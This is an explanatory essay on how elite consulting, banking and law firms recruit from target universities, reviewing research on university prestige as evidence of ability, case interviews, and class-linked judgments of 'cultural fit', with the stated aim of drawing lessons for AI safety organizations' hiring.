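# Target-school recruiting in consulting, finance and technology, and what it implies for AI safety organizations

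## How campus recruiting at elite firms works

In target-school recruiting, an employer picks a short list of universities, sends staff there to hold events and interview students, and fills most of its junior jobs with the students they meet. Investment banks, management consultancies and corporate law firms in the United States have built their entry-level hiring around this practice, and large technology companies have used versions of it. These employers pay well and turn away most applicants, which makes them an obvious model for anyone else who wants able young staff. AI safety organizations are research and policy groups that try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Whether they should follow this model depends on whether the reasons it suits these firms also apply to them, and many of those reasons come from how the process ordinarily runs.

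For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring and worked for nine months in one firm's recruiting department. The paper groups top-ranked investment banks, management consulting firms and corporate law firms together as elite professional service firms. They serve many of the same corporate clients, expect at least 65 hours of work a week, and attract the same applicants. The research dates from 2006 to 2008, so later sources are needed to show what has changed since.

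### The list

Each firm keeps its own list of target schools, the universities where it holds events, interviews candidates, and takes applications through a team that deals only with that campus. Core schools are the few target schools where the firm recruits most heavily and fills most of its places. Any university off the list is a non-target school. Rivera found that firms typically choose their schools from national prestige rankings and then keep them out of habit. Minding the Campus' *Why Elite Students Get Elite Jobs* (2015), a review of Rivera's later book *Pedigree*, describes ties to core schools that go back decades. Wilson (2015), in another review of *Pedigree*, adds that firms may turn to their other target schools when the core schools don't supply enough good candidates.

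People who know the business disagree about how many schools these firms target. In an earlier paper, Rivera singled out four "super-elite" universities and wrote that a degree from a merely top-25 school was typically not enough. Jim Manzi, who spent about ten years in consulting and became a hiring partner, objected in National Review's *How Elite Business Recruiting Really Works*. He named about 40 campuses where Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Bain or both were giving presentations and interviewing that year. He also counted more than 500 MBA graduates McKinsey, Bain and BCG had hired in one year from ten business schools other than Harvard and Stanford.

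Data on a wider set of firms mostly reconcile the two. Weinstein (2017), in *Employer Screening Costs, Recruiting Strategies, and Labor Market Outcomes*, recorded which of roughly 350 universities each of 39 prestigious finance and consulting firms recruited at. It found a recruiting relationship in 6.2 percent of the possible firm-university pairs, or about 22 universities for an average firm. That is close to the 15 to 20 institutions where recruiters spend most of their time, according to The Conversation's account of Rivera's book, and two firms' overlapping lists could easily add up to Manzi's 40. An average firm's list is therefore longer than four, but still leaves out more than 90 percent of the universities in the study.

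### From campus event to offer

Consulting firms first make contact with students at target schools before the students apply. In March 2026, Dartmouth's careers office (2026) told students that McKinsey would hold online office hours and a workshop on applications and résumés, and that Bain would visit campus to prepare them for its interviews. Firms also hold grander events and fly in senior partners for them. A lawyer quoted by Wilson says the purpose is to "make [students] feel like any other standard of life is unacceptable."

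She then applies to the team for her university, which consists of human resources staff and consultants who recently graduated from it. Weinstein, who interviewed consulting staff and university careers offices, found that team members use their knowledge of the university when they read a transcript, for example by giving more weight to a good grade in a hard course.

The firm decides in advance how many team members will interview on a student's campus, which fixes the number of interview slots. At one firm Weinstein describes, every team member rates every application on test scores, grades, courses and activities outside class, and the team averages the ratings. The team then looks more closely at applicants who are neither clear choices nor clear rejections and discusses them. Manzi describes a similar process in National Review, with three people scoring each file, and gives cutoffs.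 Applicants who scored below 750 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance test, were rejected, and those with a grade average below about 3.5 out of 4 usually were too. Because the team reads all the applications from one university together, the student competes with her own classmates for a slot. Her university's prestige mattered mostly earlier, when the firm drew up its list of target schools.

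Rivera's earlier paper, which Caplan (2011) quotes at length in *How Elite Firms Hire*, describes a much less orderly process at the same stage. Evaluators read résumés on trains, on planes and in taxis, often late at night, and spent between ten seconds and four minutes on each. Only about 15 percent reported looking at cover letters. Most firms had no standard scoring guide, so evaluators looked for whatever they personally took to be a good sign. Manzi's account and Weinstein's detailed example both concern consulting, while Rivera pooled three industries, which may explain part of the difference. Both descriptions could also be true of the same firm, since three colleagues can score a file independently and still spend only a minute each on it. Averaging their scores evens out individual quirks but doesn't correct for a preference that all three share.

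If the student gets a slot, she meets one or two employees for 20 to 45 minutes in the campus careers center or a nearby hotel, where they interview dozens of candidates back to back. In firms with several offices, her application then goes to the office she ranked first, which can invite her to a second interview or pass the application to her next choice. It rarely sends the application to an office she did not rank, because she might well decline the offer after the firm has paid for the review. The final round is three to six interviews in a row, according to Rivera. Manzi remembers a longer process at the strategy consultancies, with two rounds on campus that each eliminated most of the remaining candidates, followed by a full day of ten or more interviews at the office.

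A committee decides whom to hire. Its members work from the interviewers' written reports, which record impressions more than facts, and interviewers argue for or against the people they met. Committees typically give interviews more weight than résumés, which by this stage do little to distinguish candidates because nearly all of them have strong grades from a target school.

A student at a non-target school sees almost none of this and applies through a general online form, with no campus team behind it. In consulting, Weinstein reports, getting an entry-level job that way is "the exception and not the rule." According to Wilson's summary of Rivera, firms never consider people who answer an online advertisement unless an insider vouches for them. Rivera calls this a "sponsored contest," as Minding the Campus relays it, in which anyone may apply but only those with the right sponsor compete.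 As a result, firms learn very little about the people they exclude. If nobody interviews the online applicants, the firm has no record that could show whether it was right to pass them over.

### Who does the screening

For the most part, the firms' own consultants, bankers and lawyers read the résumés and conduct the interviews, on top of full-time client work. Rivera found that they had very little training in interviewing. Human resources staff mainly handle logistics. Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field* (2015) quotes Rivera, who spent time in the role, describing it as "part secretaries, part maids, part therapists."

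Firms benefit from this arrangement because the interviewer knows the job and may soon work with the candidate. But clients don't pay for time spent on applications, so every interviewer has a reason to want a small pool of good candidates, which a short list of universities supplies. An interviewer with no training or scoring guide can also rely heavily on personal taste.

Interviews differ by industry. In Rivera's account, law firm interviews are informal conversations that test only how the candidate gets on with people. Banks do much the same but add a few elementary finance questions, such as how to value a company. Consulting firms come closest to testing the work itself, through the case interview. After a short conversation, the interviewer describes a business problem, and the candidate spends 20 to 30 minutes talking through a solution. Manzi gives a higher figure, about 44 minutes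 of a 45-minute interview, and says the case is meant to recreate the hardest part of the job, which is turning an unfamiliar problem into mathematics, doing the calculation under pressure, and translating the result back into advice.

The case interview is the best argument that these firms select for ability, but campus recruiting weakens that argument somewhat by helping some students prepare. Dartmouth's careers office advised students short of time to practice three to five cases a week, and pointed them to a library of more than 600. It also offered coaches, in addition to a workshop that Bain was holding on campus. Rivera says in Kellogg Insight that cases have their own elaborate code and that people in the industry teach it best, which favors students who can meet them. A good performance therefore reflects both reasoning and rehearsal, and an interviewer cannot easily tell how much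 of each. Practice material is now widely available online, so the advantage is probably smaller than when Rivera did her fieldwork.

### Yearly classes

Elite firms hire graduates in annual classes that start together and go through intensive training together. Hiring this way is convenient because it fits the university calendar, and necessary because turnover is high. Most new hires leave within four years, and a significant share leave after only two, partly because the firms design their promotion systems expecting many to go. The firms therefore need a dependable annual supply of juniors more than they need any particular person.

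Training also changes what the firm looks for. Evaluators told Rivera that their work was "not rocket science" and that new hires would learn what they needed on the job, so technical knowledge counted for little in hiring. After the first screen, most evaluators cared more about whether a candidate would fit in than about coursework or work experience. This is reasonable for an employer that trains everyone from the beginning, but it would be odd for a small research group that needs its next hire to run experiments in the first month.

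### Scale, history and the 2026 calendar

Weinstein traces campus recruiting to the Westinghouse Electric Company in the late 1800s, long before the modern consulting firm. It was still rare in 1944, when an estimated 1,000 of 412,471 businesses recruited on campuses, about a quarter of one percent. By 2014, 77 percent of 275 employers in a trade association's survey held campus interviews, and 59 percent of their new hires had come through them. Elite firms came to depend on campus recruiting fairly late. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, which PJ Media reposted in part, Rivera said they moved to it from informal networks around the 1980s. Some companies outside these industries also recruit from short lists of schools. Angelo (2026) reports a survey in which 26 percent of companies did so in 2025, up from 17 percent in 2022.

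Some firms budget a million dollars a year for recruiting at core schools, and some also make sizeable gifts to universities in return for access to students. According to figures Rivera published in 2012, people with a bachelor's degree earned $70,000 to $100,000 in their first year in consulting and $70,000 to $150,000 in banking, including bonuses. New lawyers earned $175,000 to $330,000, most of them near the bottom of that range. Within a firm, starting salaries did not vary by university attended.

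Pay at this level attracts many applicants. Davies (2026), in *How to get a senior banker to like you, a technique*, says investment banking internships receive a hundred applications for every place. Goldman's latest summer class had about 2,500 people, according to McMurray (2026) in *Goldman Sachs' most junior bankers don't want to speak to you*. At Davies's ratio, a class that size would attract about 250,000 applications.

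Some firms have automated part of their screening. In 2016 Goldman stopped holding first-round interviews on elite campuses and asked every applicant, from any university, to record a video interview. Other firms now use games that score candidates automatically. *Animating Inequality* (Rivera, 2026) finds that these games widen the set of people who can apply to elite firms but preserve key advantages of the groups that have historically done well there.

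Recruiting has also moved earlier. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Wall Street wants UF students earlier than ever* (2026) reports that banks already recruited as early as the second year of university, so students have to begin preparing in their first. In February 2026, McKinsey moved its search for summer 2027 interns from June to the spring, and Bain followed, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey, Bain Rush to Hire College Interns Before Big Banks Do* (2026). Both set a deadline of March 29. Bain kept a second deadline of August 31, which it recommended to students who wanted more time to explore firms and prepare, in a message shared by Tufts University (2026). BCG kept a June 2 deadline for its summer role, according to Tufts University's *Consulting Recruiting Timelines*, and the three firms' deadlines for full-time jobs fell in July and August.

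For most students, the March deadline meant applying in the spring of their second year for an internship after their third. Bentley University's *Another Application Date Moved UP* (2026) warned its students that they would need to have a referral and be ready for interviews by then. A second-year student in March has about three semesters of grades and has usually done little work in the field. A firm that chooses earlier sees less of what an applicant has done at university and has to rely more on the university's decision to admit her.

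## The university's name as evidence of ability

A firm that relies on a university's admission decision treats the university's name as evidence of a candidate's ability. Most of what researchers know about how elite firms use that evidence comes from Rivera's study, which is better at showing what the firms believe than whether they are right.

### How Rivera studied the screeners

Rivera divided her 120 interviews, each 40 to 90 minutes long, evenly among banking, consulting and law. She spoke to hiring partners, managing directors, human resources managers, and the mid-level staff who read résumés and meet candidates. She asked what they looked for and what they had thought of recent applicants. Those who screened résumés also evaluated a set of invented résumés aloud. The invented candidates had all attended selective universities and met the firms' minimum grades, but they differed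 in sex, ethnicity, university prestige, grades, previous employer and activities. Because several of these varied at once, the exercise shows how screeners reasoned but cannot isolate the effect of a university's name.

She did her fieldwork at a firm she calls Holt Halliday, where she followed recruitment at one elite professional school as an unpaid "recruiting intern." The firm and the ethics board that reviewed her research kept her out of the interviews, so she questioned the interviewers afterward. She also sat in on the meetings where they chose whom to hire.

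Rivera observed one firm, never saw an interview, and had no measure of how well anyone later did the job. She acknowledges that her own Ivy League background may have encouraged people to stress high-status pursuits when they talked to her. Attitudes may have changed since her fieldwork. AEI's *Employers Should Drop Hiring Preferences for "Elite 34" Colleges* (2024) cites newspaper reports that some employers have stopped favoring elite graduates and that a few hold an Ivy League degree against an applicant, but it calls these cases anecdotal.

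### What screeners read into a name

*Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (Rivera, 2011) found that firms most often used educational credentials to seek and screen résumés. Screeners set four or five universities apart from all others and did not consider Michigan or Berkeley prestigious. Most skipped transcripts and cover letters.

The harder a university was to get into, the smarter the evaluators assumed its students to be, whatever those students had done after they arrived. They did not think elite universities taught anything especially useful. In the passages Caplan quotes, evaluators call the teaching there "overly theoretical" or even "useless," and credit less prestigious universities with more practical training.

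Some evaluators also drew moral conclusions from a candidate's university. They assumed that a student at a lesser-known university had chosen to go there, and took the choice as a sign of poor judgment or a lack of foresight. Most evaluators used grades to rank candidates within a school and to judge how well a person coped with pressure, but did not think grades measured intelligence.

About a third of evaluators did not use prestige as a signal. Evaluators who had attended top schools were more likely to use it than those who had attended other selective institutions, so a candidate's chances depended partly on who read her résumé. One lawyer in Rivera's 2012 paper had finished at the top of her class at a less prestigious law school, and unlike most of her colleagues she took top students from such schools seriously. A consultant with an Ivy League degree admitted that he didn't know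 how hard it was to get into other universities or to do well there. Perhaps people favor the route they took into the firm, or perhaps they just understand the kind of school they attended.

### What has to be true

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person by the average of her group when information about the person herself is scarce or expensive. A recruiter who prefers an unknown Harvard graduate to an unknown graduate of a state university is judging each by the average of their university.

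The evaluators' reasoning also resembles the model of signaling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. If education takes less effort for able people than for others, getting a degree reveals ability the graduate already had, so employers can sensibly pay more for the degree even if the university taught her nothing. The rival explanation for the higher pay is that students gain skills or contacts at university.

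A firm that believes the signaling account still needs four claims to be true before it can use a university's name to reject people:

- Admission to the university selects for ability.
- That ability matters in the job.
- The name adds something to what the firm can learn in other ways.
- People who went elsewhere are rarely as able.

### How well admission selects for ability

Colombia has unusually good data because nearly every student there takes a national admission exam at the end of high school. *The Big Sort* (MacLeod, Riehl and colleagues, 2017) defines a college's reputation as the average exam score of its graduates and measures how much those graduates' scores differ. At the median college, the scores of the middle half of graduates spanned 32 percentile points, a range wide enough to include the average scores of more than 80 percent of colleges. An employer who knew only where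 someone had studied would therefore know rather little about her score.

American universities probably sort students by ability more thoroughly. MacLeod and colleagues cite a study in which knowing which college a graduate attended fully revealed their score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of general aptitude. This supports firms' use of a university's name as evidence of ability, but the finding concerns the whole range of American colleges, and a firm that separates Harvard from Berkeley is relying on a much smaller difference.

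The most selective private universities also admit people for reasons other than academic ability. *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, by the economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman, examined the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League plus MIT, Chicago, Duke and Stanford). It found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend one as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Two-thirds of the gap came from higher admission rates. The colleges favored recruited athletes and the children of alumni, and they gave weight to non-academic credentials such as activities and recommendation letters. None of these advantages predicted how well students did afterward, according to *Brown Alumni Magazine* (2024).

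An employer who sees only the university's name cannot tell which students were admitted this way. The firms may even repeat the error, since Rivera found that they then screened résumés for impressive extracurricular activities, much as the universities had.

At a 2019 event described in NYU Law's *Lauren Rivera questions meritocratic assumptions in Big Law hiring*, Rivera went further, saying that students at the most elite schools are not the smartest "by any means," but are the wealthiest. Her study cannot support the claim about intelligence, because she did not measure anyone's ability. The admissions research doesn't establish it either, because a university can favor the rich among applicants with similar scores and still have a student body whose scores are far above average. The university's name is still evidence of ability, though weaker evidence than the firms suppose.

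### Whether the job needs that ability

The evaluators who wanted the smartest students also thought that new hires could learn the job in training. If so, a firm needs people above some level of ability and gains little by insisting on the university with the highest admissions standards. Consulting firms can answer that some of their work resembles the hard analysis in a case interview. Law firms and banks have a weaker defense, because their interviews barely test for analytical ability.

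The name might also be useful for reasons unrelated to ability. One commenter on Kling's *Grist for Bryan* (2011), a blog post about hiring, would not care where a capable software engineer had studied, but would prefer graduates of top universities for work with wealthy clients. This is only one reader's opinion, but the distinction is fair. A degree that reassures clients can be worth paying for even if it doesn't predict the quality of the analysis, but only for an employer with such clients.

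If universities do teach something useful, the evaluators may be right to favor elite graduates, but for the wrong reason. MacLeod and colleagues tested this by following earnings over time. If a university's name only signals ability, it should matter less as a career goes on, because employers can see the person's work. But among graduates in Colombia with the same admission score, the link between college reputation and earnings grew stronger with experience.

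The researchers could not tell whether the cause was teaching, classmates, professional contacts, or employers who invest more in the graduates of well-known colleges. Higher pay also doesn't prove that these graduates do better work. American evidence suggests that the university itself plays a smaller role. MacLeod and colleagues cite work by Dale and Krueger, which found that attending a selective college raised earnings, but mostly for minority students. Most other elite graduates may earn more mainly because of what they were like before they enrolled.

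### What the name adds to a test

A made-up example shows how a school's name and a test result combine as evidence. Suppose that 40 percent of applicants from a listed school are qualified for a job, compared with 10 percent of applicants from elsewhere. The firm gives them all a test, which 90 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified applicants pass.

If 100 people apply from the listed school, 36 of the 40 qualified applicants pass the test, as do 12 of the 60 unqualified ones, so 36 of the 48 who pass, or 75 percent, are qualified. If 100 people apply from elsewhere, 9 of the 10 qualified applicants pass, as do 18 of the 90 unqualified ones, so only 9 of the 27 who pass, or 33 percent, are qualified. The firm should therefore be more than twice as confident in an applicant from the listed school as in one from elsewhere who also passed. A firm that uses the name this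 way is reasoning correctly, provided its starting figures are right.

If the firm then gives everyone who passed a second, independent test, repeating the calculation from 75 and 33 percent gives the figures in the third row below.

| Test results | Chance of being qualified, listed school | Chance of being qualified, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 10% |
| One pass | 75% | 33% |
| Two passes | 93% | 69% |
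| Three passes | 98% | 91% |
| One failure | 8% | 1% |

The gap between the two groups widens from 30 percentage points to 42 after one passed test, then shrinks to 24 after two and 7 after three. Three tests of this quality can therefore nearly replace the university's name, but one cannot. Each pass multiplies the odds that someone is qualified by 4.5, while coming from the listed school multiplies them by six, so the name is slightly stronger evidence than one pass. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the test should usually count for more, because an applicant from elsewhere who passes is about four times as likely to be qualified as a listed-school applicant who fails.

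Real tests are more complicated than this. A second test is independent only if unqualified people who passed the first are no more likely than other unqualified people to pass the second. Two case interviews probably violate that condition, since someone who has rehearsed cases will do better in both. The firm would then learn less from the second pass, and the university's name would keep more of its value as evidence. Coaching also weakens the evidence from a pass. If preparation on campus let 40 percent of unqualified applicants from listed schools pass, instead of 20 percent, the firm could be only 60 percent sure that a listed-school applicant who passed once was qualified, instead of 75 percent.

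MacLeod and colleagues build the same idea into a model of pay. An employer estimates a worker's skill from her college's reputation, other evidence at hiring, and her work since. The employer weights each source in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its variance. If the college, the other evidence and each year of work are equally precise, the college gets half the weight at hiring, a third after one year and a tenth after eight.

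In 2004, Colombia's testing agency began introducing exit exams for college students, one group of fields at a time, and many graduates began to list their scores when they applied for jobs. The researchers compared fields that had an exam with fields that did not yet have one, using the earnings of about 146,000 graduates. Before the exams, among graduates with the same admission score, those from a college whose reputation was 10 percentile points higher earned roughly 14 percent more. The exams cut that premium by nearly a third and raised the return to a graduate's own admission score by more than half. Employers rarely saw admission scores, so the most likely explanation is that they had been using the college to estimate individual ability and relied on it less once they could see exit exam scores.

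Estimates of the effect range from about a seventh to two-fifths of the original premium, depending on which fields the researchers compared, and become imprecise when they allow each field its own trend over time. But all the estimates have the same sign. Average earnings also rose, which could mean that the exams helped employers and graduates find better matches.

Grades also convey some of the same information as the university's name. *Worker Signals among New College Graduates* (Hershbein, 2013) models employers who look at both. If admission to a selective college already reveals a lot about a student's ability, her grades should affect her pay less than the same grades would at a less selective one. Hershbein found this pattern in five data sets running from the early 1960s to the late 2000s, and it grew stronger as colleges sorted students more by ability. This partly supports the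 firms' approach, because it means that a university's name has become more informative over time. But it also means that grades are most informative at the universities the firms leave off their lists, so the lawyer who took top students from lesser law schools seriously was using evidence that most of her colleagues ignored.

### Able people who went elsewhere

A hedge fund trader who commented on Caplan's post asked why a firm would look at a university like Duke, "potentially getting a dummy," when it could fill the job from Harvard. The trader also described final rounds of 6 to 18 interviews that were almost entirely puzzles. A firm would have little reason to hold these interviews if a Harvard degree guaranteed ability.

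The trader's question is about rates, and rates can mislead when one group is tiny. The twelve Ivy-Plus colleges have 0.8 percent of American college students, according to Slow Boring's *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility*. Suppose that 40 percent of their students could do a certain job. There would be as many able students outside the twelve as inside even if only one in 310 students elsewhere could do it. If one in ten could, those outside would outnumber those inside by 31 to 1. Similarly, the twelve colleges produced 11.6 percent of chief executives, more than fourteen times their share of students, but 88 percent of chief executives attended none of them. Elite hiring probably helped some of the 11.6 percent become chief executives.

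An applicant from an unlisted university can therefore be less likely to be qualified than one from a listed university, even if most qualified people attended an unlisted one. Which fact matters more to an employer depends largely on how much it costs to assess each applicant.

There is less support for judging a student's character by their choice of university. Chetty, Deming and Friedman attribute a third of the Ivy-Plus attendance gap between rich and middle-class children with comparable test scores to differences in who applies and who accepts a place. MacLeod and colleagues cite work by Hoxby and Avery showing that disadvantaged students are less likely than equally able peers to apply to reputable colleges. Attendance at a lesser-known university, which an evaluator might take as a sign of poor judgment, therefore often reflects family background.

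An employer that can recognize these people may even profit from its competitors' reliance on names. *Signaling to Experts* (Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to firms that differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some able workers skip the costly credential, and the better-informed firms hire them at a profit. A firm that cannot judge ability well does better to rely on the credential. As more firms use their own judgment, it becomes safer for able people to skip the credential, which gives those firms more such people to find. The model can have more than one stable outcome, some better than others, so firms' current heavy reliance on credentials does not show that they have found the best way to hire.

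## Polish and cultural fit

Among candidates who already have the right university and grades, interviewers choose largely on how people come across in person. At the firm where Rivera did her fieldwork, nothing on a candidate's résumé predicted her interview ratings or whether she got an offer. Evaluators often explained their choices by saying whether someone was a good fit. "Fit" can mean a candidate's manner with clients, her similarity to the people already there, or her attitude to work, and the evidence for each is different.

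### Polish, fit and work values

Polish is the speech, manner and composure that evaluators think will win a client's trust. A consultant whom Rivera calls Eugene described it as behaving professionally and presenting an opinion "respectfully but also convincingly." Evaluators believed that polish could be coached, and these firms train every new hire, so a lack of polish is an odd reason to reject someone.

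The evaluators Rivera studied used "cultural fit" to mean similarity to current staff in leisure interests, background and self-presentation. For Eugene, one of the evaluators, a candidate with good fit was someone he would enjoy spending time with and want on his own team. Evaluators judged fit mostly by what candidates did in their free time.

Management scholars who recommend hiring for fit usually mean a match between a person's work values or personality and the way an organization operates. For example, a person who likes to work alone may be unhappy in a firm that does everything in teams. Rivera cites Jennifer Chatman's study of public accounting firms as evidence that such matches can improve satisfaction, performance and retention. Chatman's research doesn't support hiring people because they share the staff's hobbies, though a firm that calls both things "fit" could easily think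 it does.

Evaluators defined polish and fit as separate criteria but sometimes conflated them in interviews. One banker, describing candidates he had clicked with, told Rivera that "you feel like they can hit it off with anybody." Another banker's favorite recent candidate had, like her, run the New York marathon. Two marathon runners will probably get along in an interview, but their conversation is weak evidence of how the candidate would handle an angry client.

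### How much fit counts

The firms required evaluators to rate fit when they read résumés and in both rounds of interviews, so even people who disliked the criterion applied it. One consultant thought fit should not be considered at all, but used it because the firm wanted it.

Rivera asked evaluators to rank the criteria they used in job interviews. Fit came first for 60 percent of the people she interviewed: 30 of 40 in law, 26 of 40 in banking and 16 of 40 in consulting. Polish was the next most common first choice, followed by analytical skill.

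Consultants may have put less weight on fit because the case interview gave them something else to judge, though the three industries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm that explanation. One consultant said that a perfect fit who "absolutely bombed the case" would still be rejected. But the case did not always decide the outcome. Another consultant recalled advancing a candidate whose case performance "wasn't the best," but who he thought would soon be everyone's best friend.

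About four-fifths of evaluators judged fit by asking themselves whether they would want the candidate's company during a flight delay, a rule of thumb that human resources staff often endorsed. A banking director called it the "stranded in the airport test" and imagined being stuck in Minneapolis during a snowstorm. He also expected some basic skills, but among candidates who had them, the test mattered most.

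Many evaluators also thought their firm had a personality, such as sporty, intellectual, scrappy or "country club," and looked for people who matched it. Rivera saw this in their reactions to Blake, one of her invented candidates, who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. The hiring manager of a self-described "rough and tumble" law firm turned him down because of those sports, although his grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant work experience, which few law students have. A human resources manager at an upper-crust investment bank picked him because of the same sports, which she thought would help him get along on the trading floor. A lawyer at a third firm said he usually passed over anyone with a strong passion outside work.

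Neither manager had met Blake, and both inferred his whole manner from three sports. Those inferences were weak even if, as a defender of fit could argue, Blake's results should vary by firm. Interviewers could make the same mistake after meeting a candidate. At Rivera's field site, a manager argued against a man who had done well on the case and spoken well, because his interest in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him "too intellectual," and the firm did not invite him back.

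### How similarity raises a rating

Similarity helped candidates partly because the firms had made it an official criterion. Of the 120 evaluators Rivera interviewed, 117 described it as one without prompting. She found that similarity also helped in two less official ways, through what evaluators understood and through what they felt. At least 94 evaluators used similarity in each of these ways.

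An evaluator understands a familiar background better. A banker who had gone to Yale knew that its major in ethics, politics and economics was among the university's most competitive, while a colleague might have assumed it was easy and discounted the candidate's grades. An employer could get more of this advantage by using evaluators from more kinds of university.

Many evaluators defined merit by their own history. A lawyer who had uneven grades in her first year of law school overlooked candidates' grades, despite her firm's policy, because she had turned out to be a good lawyer. A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked the two athletes first and second among the invented candidates, and declined to interview others with higher grades, more prestigious universities and relevant work experience. A consulting director said that in case interviews, interviewers who were very fast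 at mathematics wanted to hire people like themselves, and intuitive thinkers like her did the same. She thought the firm needed both.

The emotional route mattered most when the hiring committee met. With so many candidates to discuss, a candidate needed a champion excited enough to argue for her, and evaluators told Rivera that few things excited them as much as a shared interest. Excitement also affected what evaluators chose to find out. The banking director with the airport test admitted that if he was getting on well with a candidate, he would skip the numerical questions to avoid seeing the candidate struggle, then report that things had gone well. A committee reading that report might wrongly assume the candidate had answered those questions well.

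Similarity could also help an outsider. One soft-spoken banker, who felt unlike most people at his firm, had fought for a candidate only once, for a shy but very determined man who got the job. A more varied group of interviewers would spread this advantage among more kinds of people, but it would not make any one interviewer's judgment more accurate.

### How hobbies and manner reveal class

Rivera found that judgments of fit favored a certain class background. She did not find that they were a cover for bias by race or sex, and at her field site women and members of ethnic minorities got offers at higher rates than men and white applicants. Evaluators favored activities that are common in the white upper-middle class and that take years of money and effort from both children and parents. They also checked whether candidates had pursued an interest seriously, so taking one up a month before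 the interview would not work. Less affluent students are more likely to believe that classroom results matter most for their future, and to spend their time accordingly.

Rivera's invented résumés could not isolate the effect of class. *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016) reports an experiment that she and András Tilcsik designed to do so. They applied to 316 law firm offices in 14 American cities as fictitious students at selective but non-elite law schools. The résumés were identical except for randomly assigned signals of sex and class. Class signals included hobbies, such as sailing and polo on the upper-class résumés and pick-up soccer on the lower-class ones.

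According to Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, the jobs were summer positions that often lead to full-time offers. Sixteen percent of the higher-class men heard back from the firm, compared with 6 percent of lower-class women, 4 percent of higher-class women and 1 percent of lower-class men. If each version of the résumé went to a quarter of the offices, those rates amount to about 13, 5, 3 and 1 callbacks, so the order of the bottom three groups means little. But the higher-class men's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant, and it can't reflect better qualifications because the credentials were the same.

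To find out why, Rivera and Tilcsik surveyed 210 practicing lawyers and interviewed 20 who hired for large firms. The lawyers thought higher-class candidates were better suited to the culture and clients of a large firm. Higher-class women got no overall benefit from this because the lawyers also stereotyped them as less committed to a demanding full-time career.

Polish also reflects class. For a 2015 report to Britain's Social Mobility and Child Poverty Commission, Louise Ashley and colleagues interviewed staff at leading law, accountancy and financial firms. They found that the firms defined talent partly as confidence and polish, and that interviewees recognized that these qualities were linked to a middle-class upbringing. In a 2016 report, Ashley and colleagues described investment bankers who still held it against a man if he wore brown shoes with a business suit. A new employee could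 learn that rule in a minute, and an applicant who breaks it shows a recruiter mainly that nobody had told him about it.

### Where the gap opens in India

Most studies of hiring have data on either the first response to an application or the final list of people hired. The economist Soumitra Shukla obtained records of every stage in between for about 4,200 graduates of an elite Indian college, who applied for more than 1,000 jobs. Most of the employers were multinational companies based in the United States or Europe.

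The college reserves about half its places for students from disadvantaged castes. In Shukla (2024), *Making the Elite*, these students earned about 10 percent less than classmates with similar grades, entrance exam scores and work experience. Each job paid all its hires the same, so the gap arose because students from disadvantaged castes got offers for lower-paying jobs. Every employer screened in four rounds, and the table shows how much less likely these students were to pass each round than comparable classmates.

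| Round | Average share who passed | Shortfall for disadvantaged castes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of applications | 60% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Written test | 81% | less than 0.1 points |
| Group debate | 26% | less than 0.1 points |
| Personal interview | 26% | 29 points |

If equal numbers from each group reached the interview, a 29-point gap around an average offer rate of 26 percent would mean that about 41 percent of advantaged candidates got an offer, compared with 12 percent of the others. These figures are rough because Shukla's estimate adjusts for differences in students' records. Firms also often held one interview for several jobs, and Shukla counted each job separately, so the data contain fewer independent decisions than they seem to.

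The debate round helps distinguish polish from fit. Recruiters watched two teams, 30 to 35 students in all, debate a general question for a few hours, such as whether social media is a good thing. They judged communication, mannerisms, confidence and teamwork, which together come close to polish. Students from disadvantaged castes did as well as anyone else, so a lack of polish probably doesn't explain what happened to them in the interview.

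The interview was unstructured and not technical. Shukla had no transcripts and relied on other research to describe what interviewers usually ask. *In the Name of Globalisation* (Jodhka and Newman, 2007) draws on managers' accounts of hiring at large companies in India. Nearly all the managers said that firms should recruit strictly on merit, but they also thought it important to ask about family background. One said the basic assumption was that "a good person comes from a good and educated family." They saw little contradiction in this, because they believed a person's upbringing showed whether she would fit in, earn clients' trust and stay at the company.

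Shukla tested whether employers had let weaker students through the early rounds to look fair and then rejected them at the end. He found no sign of this in the jobs that eliminated the most applicants before the interview, where employers would have had to favor disadvantaged students noticeably in the early rounds to keep the castes balanced.

It is harder to tell whether the interviewers were penalizing caste itself or the backgrounds and hobbies that go with it. Shukla thinks caste is more likely. Most students' names and appearance don't reliably reveal their caste, so an employer would learn it only by asking about family and home. But among the roughly 15 percent with distinctive surnames, the gap appeared as soon as employers read the applications, which suggests that at least some employers were reacting to caste and not to fit. The study is therefore better evidence about unstructured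 conversation as a method than about fit as a criterion. In a 2022 version of *Making the Elite*, Shukla estimated that employers valued an advantaged caste as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in college grades.

### The firms' reasons

The firms' first reason for caring how candidates come across is client trust. They sell advice to large companies, and a junior employee who offends a client can cost the firm far more than her salary. This is a good reason to want polish, whether the firm hires for it or teaches it.

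Client contact is a weaker reason to want fit. In Rivera's rankings, consultants valued fit least, even though new consultants deal with clients more than new bankers or lawyers do. Lawyers, whose new hires have the least client contact, valued it most. We would expect the opposite if client contact made fit important. Similarly, in India, Shukla found an interview gap of about 30 points both in jobs that involved clients and in jobs that did not.

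Clients may prefer advisers from their own class, as some of the lawyers in Rivera and Tilcsik's study implied. If so, a firm could profit by hiring such people even if their work was no better. But this evidence comes from the people who do the hiring. Nobody in these studies asked clients what they prefer, or compared how much business employees from different classes brought in.

The second reason is the long hours. A law partner told Rivera she wanted to know whether she could sit across a table from a new lawyer at two in the morning while finishing a brief. People who work nights and weekends together often have little other social life, so they value pleasant company. Pleasant company also helps the firm recruit. At a campus presentation Rivera attended, a managing partner promised students a "lifelong network of close friends."

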